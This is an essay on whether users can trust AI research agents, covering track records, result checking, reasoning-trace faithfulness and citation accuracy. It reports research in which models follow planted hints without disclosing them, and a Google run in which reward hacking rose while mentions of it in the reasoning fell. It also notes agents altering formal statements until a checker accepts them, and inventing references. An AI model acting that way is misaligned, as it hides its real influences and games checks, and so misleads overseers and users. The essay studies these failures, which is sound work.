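Reliabilists can reply that this only shows that a single average is the wrong record to keep. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties computational reliabilism to a given task and treats reliability as a defeasible reason for using an output, so the teacher could set that reason aside if she learned that her question was unusual. Durán similarly says that algorithms may be only "locally" reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the local doctors' best judgement. When knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis likewise advises choosing a model by its performance on the intended use.

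Separate records would solve the invented example. A user who knew that the agent was right on only 60% of novel questions could treat its answer as a lead to follow up. But the narrower the class, the fewer cases there are to judge by. Suppose an agent has answered $n$ questions of some type, all correctly. The highest error rate $r$ that such a run leaves reasonably open, by the usual 5% standard, is given by

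$$(1-r)^n = 0.05.$$

With 20 correct answers, $r$ is about 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 correct answers and no mistakes, for each type of question.

By then the company may have replaced the model. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting their prompts in July 2026. Before the tests began, Google had withdrawn another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was redirecting requests for it to a newer one. Old records can mislead in either direction. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user relying on the older figure would have been too suspicious of the new model.

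Testers can build a kind of track record even for novel questions if they copy CASP and ask about results that exist but are not yet public. They could ask an agent to predict the outcomes of hundreds of trials, including one on creatine, shortly before publication. This would be much better evidence than a test on published facts, but it would cover only questions that somebody was about to settle. The teacher would still have to decide whether her question was similar enough to those.

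The teacher also has only one report. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. A laboratory that handles thousands of cases can plan for a known error rate. The same rate can justify the teacher in believing her report, but it may still be one of the wrong ones, and she can't tell from the agent's record whether it is.

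## The view that a result can be checked without knowing how it was found

Anyone can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the person who made it or knowing how she found them. On the third view, AI-generated research can earn trust in the same way. If somebody tests the result in the teacher's report, she no longer has to wonder whether the report is one of the agent's occasional failures, because the test is of that report rather than the agent's average performance.

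### How people find an idea and how they justify it

The view rests on Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, drawn in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and argued that a theory of knowledge should therefore study a tidied-up substitute, close to the form in which people present their reasoning to others. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it in public.

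According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton thought that a good method both led to new knowledge and validated it. During the nineteenth century, more philosophers came to think that scientists establish a hypothesis by testing its consequences, and with this came the view that an idea's merit does not depend on where it came from. If that is right, a hypothesis is no worse for having come from an opaque machine.

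Eamon Duede, whose point about hypotheses Koskinen accepts, applies the distinction to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022). In one of his cases, the best theory of where earthquake aftershocks occur scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an opaque network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of these quantities, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They then had to justify the improved theory by its physics and its own predictions, so nobody needed to know how the network worked.

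Duede concedes that opacity matters when people treat the network's output as the finding. The teacher treats her report this way, and she has no second investigation to support it. The third view helps her only if someone can test the output directly.

### An untrusted finder and a trusted checker

To factor 8,051 without a shortcut, a person can try the prime numbers in order and will succeed at the twenty-third, 83. A cleverer person may notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Both of them end up with the same check,

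$$83 \times 97 = 8{,}051,$$

and it is equally good for someone who guessed.

Finding a factor becomes far harder as numbers grow, but checking one hardly does. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that nobody had factored. He said little about his method beyond what was probably a joke about "good old paper and pencil". Hall (2026) points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that one division was enough to confirm the result.

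Later that month Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor a larger challenge number, RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor for 30 years). The announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), gives only the number and its two factors, which is all a checker needs. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. A wrong pair could also pass that test, so a computer should do the whole multiplication, which takes a fraction of a second.

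The general method is to have one system search for an answer and a separate one check it. Harrison and Théry (1998) used this method in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, connecting a computer algebra system to a theorem prover. The searching system can be opaque or unreliable, because a sound checker rejects any wrong answer. The user then loses some time but does not accept a falsehood.

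Some answers need an extra piece of evidence to make them easy to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls this a certificate, or witness. One of the paper's examples amounts to dividing guests between two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If a program finds a way to do it, the seating plan is the certificate. If it reports that no plan works, the certificate is a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people. For example, if Anna has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Anna, two of them must share a table, so no plan can work. A checker given such a ring doesn't need to try every possible seating, of which there are over 500 million for 30 guests.

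The user has to understand why the ring proves that the seating is impossible, and McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding just as important as keeping the checker simple. She doesn't have to know how the program found the ring, or even that such a ring always exists when the seating is impossible.

Language models have already produced results that can be checked without knowing how they were found. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses a search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges). A model wrote short programs to build cap sets, a separate program scored them, and the model then tried to improve the better ones. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, beating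 the previous record of 496. Any two points have exactly one third point that would complete a line, so checking the result means confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

The checker must itself be trustworthy, so the other two views also apply to it, on a smaller scale. Duede and Davey require it to be transparent. Their main example is a proof assistant such as Lean, software that mechanically checks whether a formally written proof follows from the axioms. It goes through a proof much as a person would, so someone could in principle identify which inference it is checking. They argue that people can then know a theorem even if its proof is too long for any human to read and came from a machine nobody understands. If the machine outputs the theorem but stores no proof, people can rely only on the machine's track record.

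Philosophers first had this argument about ordinary computers. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem with a program that took over a month to check 1,834 cases. Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof means relying on the claim that carefully written programs are reliable, which is a fact about equipment and not mathematics. Duede and Davey, following Tyler Burge, reply that a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma doesn't first test her memory. The dispute matters little to a user. Even if Tymoczko is right, the user is relying on a fairly simple program that does one kind of task, so it is much easier to decide which track record applies than it would be for an AI.

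### Claim, artefact and verdict

A checker can work correctly and still test the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three parts of any check. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool outputs, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

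A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the tool can't check whether the artefact matches the claim, because the claim was never part of its input. If the claim was that 83 and 97 are the *prime* factors of 8,051, the multiplication above shows only that they are factors, since 1 × 8,051 would pass the same test. For large primes, a computer can produce a certificate of primality that is quick to verify, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains.

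Eigner and colleagues tried their tools on the claim that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. Lean refuted the first reading and proved the second, but only the person who wrote the claim can say which one she meant.

Fidelity is how closely the artefact's meaning matches the claim's. Suppose the creatine report makes a claim about people over sixty, and the agent's script averages eight trials correctly, but three of the trials enrolled students. The result is correct for a population the teacher didn't ask about. A second statistics package would give the same number, but Eigner and colleagues stress that such agreement is never evidence of fidelity, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. Fidelity can also be lost if an agent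 keeps revising a formal statement until the tool accepts it, because the final statement may not mean the same as the original. This happened in a formalisation of a claimed result about the Navier–Stokes equations.

### From factors to judgements

A passed check settles much more for some research outputs than for others, and this has little to do with how hard they are to produce. Factoring RSA-896 took far more computing than a literature report does, but its factors are among the easiest results to check. A passed check settles the most for certificates, such as these factors, and for formal proofs. The factors are almost the claim itself. With a formal proof, the reasoning is secure, and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the claim was translated correctly into formal language.

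*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts coding, along with mathematics, among the tasks where checking takes less effort than solving, because a person can run the program. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. For example, an agent might write a function to remove patients who appear in two papers. The function could pass every test in which both papers use the same patient numbers, but fail when the papers number the patients differently. Eigner and colleagues cite a case in which researchers made a standard benchmark's tests more thorough, and a substantial share of the programs previously counted as correct then failed.

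A second person can recompute the numbers in a statistical analysis, such as the average effect of creatine over eight trials. Eigner and colleagues built a tool that runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the results number by number. As they say, a match shows that the computation is right for that data and plan, but not that the plan was good. The claim and the artefact can also differ more easily than in mathematics. According to Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, a claim that a treatment has no significant effect has no standard mathematical form, because units, probability distributions and sampling assumptions vary.

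A literature synthesis, such as the whole creatine report, is even harder to check. The teacher can click a link to see that the page exists and check individual sentences. But the overall conclusion also depends on which trials the agent chose and how much weight it gave them. To check that, someone has to go back to the literature, which may well take longer than the agent took to write the report.

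Interpretive judgements are the hardest to check. Suppose the report concludes that a healthy 65-year-old should probably try creatine. A pharmacologist can check the facts behind this, but no tool can determine whether a small average benefit is worth the cost and the remaining doubt about side effects. She could set a standard for "worth it" and test the conclusion against that, but most of the judgement would lie in choosing the standard.

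This ordering may also affect how good the agents become. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, agents will tend to have their worst track records on questions where users can't check the answer and have only the track record to rely on.

### Claims without a cheap check

Much of what people ask research agents is near the bottom of this ranking. McConnell and colleagues note that even within computer science, many problems have no known suitable certificate. A defender of the view can reply that most results have parts that are easier to check than the whole.

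Medvedev and colleagues tried this with four small scientific problems, including how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 to 60 °C and how many fish live in a simulated lake. An AI agent proposed a mathematical model, stated its assumptions and wrote a proof in Lean that its answer followed from those assumptions. A human researcher then had to approve the assumptions and the conclusion. Two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four problems. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the researcher had to read between 16 and 97 of those lines.

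The assumptions the researcher has to approve can matter a great deal. In another of the problems, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50 and wants the chance that the next is black. The agents knew the average share of black balls in similar boxes and how much that share varied, but they had to assume a particular shape for its distribution. Lean cannot check whether that shape is realistic.

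These problems have tidy models, which most research questions lack. Medvedev and colleagues also point out that most scientific theories generalise from observations, so no amount of data can formally prove them without further assumptions. In the creatine case, a proof could show that the average follows from the eight trials and a statistical model. The pharmacologist would still have to decide whether the people in those trials were enough like the teacher. If she can't tell, then on this view the conclusion is only a lead.

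### What the report leaves out

The cap set of 512 points proves that one of that size exists, but it doesn't show whether one with 513 points does. Showing that something does not exist is usually harder because, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* puts it, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" Sometimes a certificate can prove that too, as the ring of quarrels does. But nobody can produce a certificate showing that no good trial has found creatine useless. The report could omit the large trial that found no effect, and every sentence in it could still pass its check.

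An agent can partly deal with this by stating which databases it searched, which terms it used, what date the search ran up to, and what rule it used to exclude trials. Someone can then repeat the search to check whether any trials were left out. Whether the terms were the right ones remains a matter of judgement, but the pharmacologist can at least see them and object.

This reply has a price, though. The reader now has to know how the agent found its result, which the view had promised she could ignore. The same is true in statistics. Suppose creatine does nothing and an agent runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them appears to show an effect is

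$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors of a number by multiplying them, so how they were found doesn't matter. But if an agent runs many analyses and reports only the most favorable one, the evidence is poor even though anyone who reruns the script will get the same number. Bacon and Newton's idea that the method helps to support the conclusion holds up well here. When a conclusion depends on what a search did or did not find, the search is part of the justification, and the reader needs to see it.

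## Does seeing the reasoning help a user judge the answer?

A user who wants to know how an agent reached its conclusion will probably look first at the reasoning trace. Much of the trace resembles careful work. Even a short summary might show that the agent compared eight creatine trials and excluded a ninth because its doses were too low.

Seeing a model's reasoning trace helps a user judge the answer only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led the model to its answer, and she can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. A faithful trace can still be too technical for her to spot the mistake in it. She could also check a good argument for herself even if the trace containing it is unfaithful.

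### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers don't know a model's real reasons for an answer, but they can test whether its trace reports them by supplying a reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, so a faithful trace would mention it.

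The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), which added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

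Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Each of the 498 questions had four options, and the hints always pointed to a wrong one. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from an answer key accessed without permission. Models switched to the hinted answer in about 10,000 cases, and a separate model judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. On average, 70% of the traces did, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

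DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Scoring the same traces with a different method, which looked for telltale phrases before consulting a panel of judges, raised the average from 70% to 83%. So users can't rely on any single figure for how much a model's traces leave out. Across the experiments, though, models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also cites cases in which models denied seeing hints they had used.

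Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in their traces 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54%, and their own earlier answer only about 36%. They were thus more likely to disclose an improper influence than an ordinary one. A research agent will mostly encounter ordinary influences, such as a sign of what the user hopes to hear or a conclusion from earlier in the session.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in roughly 88% of the traces but only 29% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A word search is a crude measure, and a multiple-choice answer leaves little room to mention a hint. But the large companies mostly hide the trace, so users usually see only the answer.

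### Influences that arrive through a search

In those experiments the hint came with the question, but a research agent gets most of its material from web pages, files and other tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference matters. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The information appears, in identical words, either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

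The researchers took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. On all 15 models they tested, the trace recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the information was raw. The difference between message and tool was 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 and 77 points on OLMo 3.1-32B.

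Some of these answers probably matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the trace to show. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position even without the information. The comparison between message and tool is more convincing than the rates, because the wording was the same in both.

Suppose the teacher's agent can read her email and finds an order for a six-month supply of creatine. It might lean towards telling her the purchase was worthwhile. If these results apply here, the agent is less likely to mention the order in its trace than if she had brought it up herself.

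Asking models to disclose more doesn't reliably help. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but sometimes only because their traces became less open about information in the user's message. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning had effects that varied by model and didn't reliably close the gap.

### Reasoning that the model needs

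A hint such as "the answer is C" takes no working out, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. But a model may be unable to do a long calculation all at once, so it writes intermediate results in the trace and uses them later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do well. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

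Researchers can test whether a model depends on its reasoning trace by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. A 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, found that 30 to 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares writing a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter.

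That comparison seems too strong for traces in general, since in the maths study 40 to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. But a reader can't tell from the text which steps those are. If the agent writes that eight creatine trials average to a certain effect, it probably computed that number and used it, but if it writes that it dropped a trial because the doses were too low, it may have had another reason. The pharmacologist would want to examine this second kind of statement, and she cannot tell whether it describes the real decision.

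Most of these experiments used downloadable models. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on the leading commercial models without the full traces.

### Google's accidental penalty

A company might penalise a model when its reasoning mentions something it shouldn't do, hoping to improve its behaviour, but this can go wrong in ways Google has measured. In training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

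*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not feed into any product. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

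If shortcuts themselves became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to

$$0.364 \times 126 \approx 46.$$

Anyone judging the model by how often its reasoning discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving. But at the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it would have been worth reading.

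Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company could create the same pressure without meaning to hide anything, by training its models to write reasoning that customers found reassuring. The written reasoning might well then omit doubts and awkward details that were still part of how the model reached its answer.

### Looking inside the network

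Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly, so they don't have to rely on the model's own account of what it did. In a simple example Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel.

1. One path estimated the size of the sum and arrived at something near 92.
2. The other path dealt only with the last digits. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum has to end in 5.
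3. The model combined the two. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This wasn't the method they had traced. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

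Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that traces written beforehand misreport arithmetic. Although the explanation is false, the school method it describes is valid, and anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. But a reader who believed Claude had used that method would misjudge where the model was likely to fail, watching for mistakes in carrying when the weak point might be the estimate.

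Anthropic reported at the time that this kind of tracing captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that researchers needed a few hours to understand the results even for prompts of a few dozen words. A creatine report draws on about 100,000 tokens of new material, far more than those prompts contained.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing from a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would rely on a planted hint. Probes applied before the model began its reasoning trace predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire trace, and probes applied after the trace was complete did better. A network's internal activity can therefore reveal an influence that a reader of the trace would miss.

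However, a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. Researchers who plant hints know which answers the hints changed, so they have examples to train on. Thousands of labelled examples of agents leaving out a clinical trial for a bad reason would probably be hard to get. Probes also need access to the network's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. A pharmacologist working with a specialist could try one on a downloadable model. The teacher can't use either method on her report, but the results give her reason to doubt that an agent's account of its reasoning is complete.

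### A test with exam problems

Faithfulness would matter less to the teacher if traces helped her spot wrong answers anyway. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who couldn't easily check an answer themselves, since people who can solve a problem don't need an explanation to judge it. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and were paid $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

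The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. Everyone saw the problem and the AI's answer, and four of the groups also saw some kind of explanation:

- the full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial products show;
- an argument that the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards;
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards by another model.

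| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

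The last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. The paper also gives recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, in a separate set of figures that differ slightly from those above. Because the AI was right half the time, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers follows from recall and accuracy:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} + 1 - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

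For the reasoning trace, this is 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone and 47% for arguments on both sides, so the two sets of figures agree to within about one percentage point.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was the same for people who saw arguments for and against the answer, but only 6 points for people who saw the answer alone. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, whereas a merely persuasive explanation would have raised both. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from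 wrong ones.

The people who saw no explanation did worst on the paper's own measure of false trust. The researchers attribute this to these participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same background. The one-sided argument best fits the researchers' warning, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%.

The sample is also small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% with arguments on both sides amounts to about seven judgements. The standard error of that difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated) is

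$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100} + \frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

which is as large as the difference itself. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made several of the judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests. Arguments against an answer may well help people reject wrong ones, but this experiment can't establish it.

None of the explanations helped much. Even the best groups judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

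### Feeling that one understands

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the model that wrote the one-sided arguments was given only the problem and the answer, not DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so participants who said those arguments had helped them understand that reasoning were mistaken.

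When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. An unhelpful trace may therefore be a useful warning sign, but a helpful one seems to be weaker evidence of a correct answer than people assume.

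*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides a reasoning trace into phases, summarises them and displays them as interactive diagrams to make the trace easier to read. In a study with 18 people, users understood the model's reasoning better and with less effort than when they read the raw text. Such a tool would help a pharmacologist find the passage about a missing trial among thousands of words. But the study didn't test whether users could catch a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't claim that a trace accurately represents what the model does.

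The exam experiment also differs from ordinary use in how often the AI was wrong. Suppose people who saw the trace went on accepting 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, but the AI was now right 95% of the time. They would judge

$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.46 \approx 74\%$$

of the answers correctly, whereas somebody who accepted everything would be right about 95% of them. People would presumably accept more answers from a better system, so 74% is not a forecast. Still, reliabilists can fairly point out that a reader with a weak ability to spot errors may do worse by second-guessing a reliable system than by going along with it.

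### Mistakes that readers miss

Some flaws in reasoning are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether what happened was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound in some cases, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

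Participants caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the examples with sound reasoning, so some of the omissions they caught were probably lucky guesses. On a seven-point scale, participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, about the same as the 3.23 from those who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave an average rating of 1.99.

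The researchers also varied the tone. People reported an error 50% of the time when the wording was hedged, with words such as "might" and "possibly", and 41% of the time when it was confident, with wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt". The confident tone seems to have made them less watchful, although they did not agree more with the confident versions or say that they trusted the system more.

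Moral judgements about pictures are very different from clinical trials. People have their own opinions about the pictures, and as Park and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. But the experiment asked people outright whether there was an error, and readers of a research report get no such prompt. The result for omissions is the most worrying for research, because one of the creatine report's most likely faults is leaving out the large trial that found no effect. If the trace never mentions the trial, the teacher can't tell from it that anything is missing, and the pharmacologist may notice only because she already knows about the trial.

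She could ask another AI model to look for gaps. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, and omissions were also the hardest errors for them to find. They caught between 30 and 68% of them. In one test, the wording of the prompt made a big difference. A model caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error to look for, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions caught 90% but also raised a false alarm on half of the sound examples. The missing steps in this test concerned a picture and a text that the model had been given. To notice a missing trial, a model would have to search the literature again.

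### Objections, contradictions and sources

Asking for the case against a conclusion takes little effort, and the teacher can do it without seeing a trace, so it may be worth doing even without strong evidence from the exam experiment. The quality of the response may vary a lot. In one exam problem, the AI correctly worked out an integral using a symmetry argument. The case against this answer was that somebody might misapply the symmetry or make an error in a later step. There was no mistake to find, and these warnings would fit almost any solution.

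For the creatine report, an objection that the trials may have been too small is nearly as generic. An objection that names a large trial and gives its result is much more useful, because the teacher can look up the trial. If the trial doesn't exist or found something else, she can dismiss the objection. If the objection is accurate and the report leaves the trial out, she has learned of an omission she probably wouldn't have noticed by reading the agent's reasoning.

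Experiments with general-knowledge questions suggest something similar. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its text was inconsistent. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and a source lets her check the answer against something other than the model's own words.

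## Do citations make a report checkable?

A citation gives the teacher something she can check without knowing how the agent works. If the creatine report links to a source for its claim that a trial found better word recall in people over sixty, she can open the page and look. Nearly every research agent provides these links, but few users see a full reasoning trace.

For the links to make the report checkable, five things have to be true:

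1. The source exists.
2. The link opens.
3. The page is on the right topic.
4. The page supports the sentence.
5. The sources, taken together, represent the evidence fairly.

Anyone can see whether a link opens and roughly what the page is about. Deciding whether a trial report supports the sentence that cites it takes more reading and sometimes expertise in pharmacology. Judging whether the sources are representative requires knowing about sources the report doesn't cite.

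### Invented addresses and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answer to 100 research questions. A program requested each page and, if it didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy meant the page had once existed, and the researchers treated dead addresses without one as invented. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3 to 13% had probably never existed.

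The deep research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst of the ten. It cited 113 web addresses per question, and about 15 of them (13.3%) were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and invented one or two. Medical questions may be particularly risky. In a larger test across 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

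Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high. Their method counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it.

The models in that study are now old, and the problem seems to have shrunk. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1 to 2% of the cited addresses were invented. Most of these conversations were ordinary chat, though, and Rao and colleagues found that invented addresses were more common in long research reports. The fault is also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10 to 20%, often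 because a site blocked automated visitors.

Invented references have ended up in published research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found 30 in 14 papers. One reference credited prominent researchers with a paper they had never written. The proceedings of the field's main American conference contained 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but a teacher who follows a link to a genuine paper may find that it cites a source that doesn't exist.

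### Pages that don't support the sentence

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time. But how often those pages supported the sentences ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the sentence.

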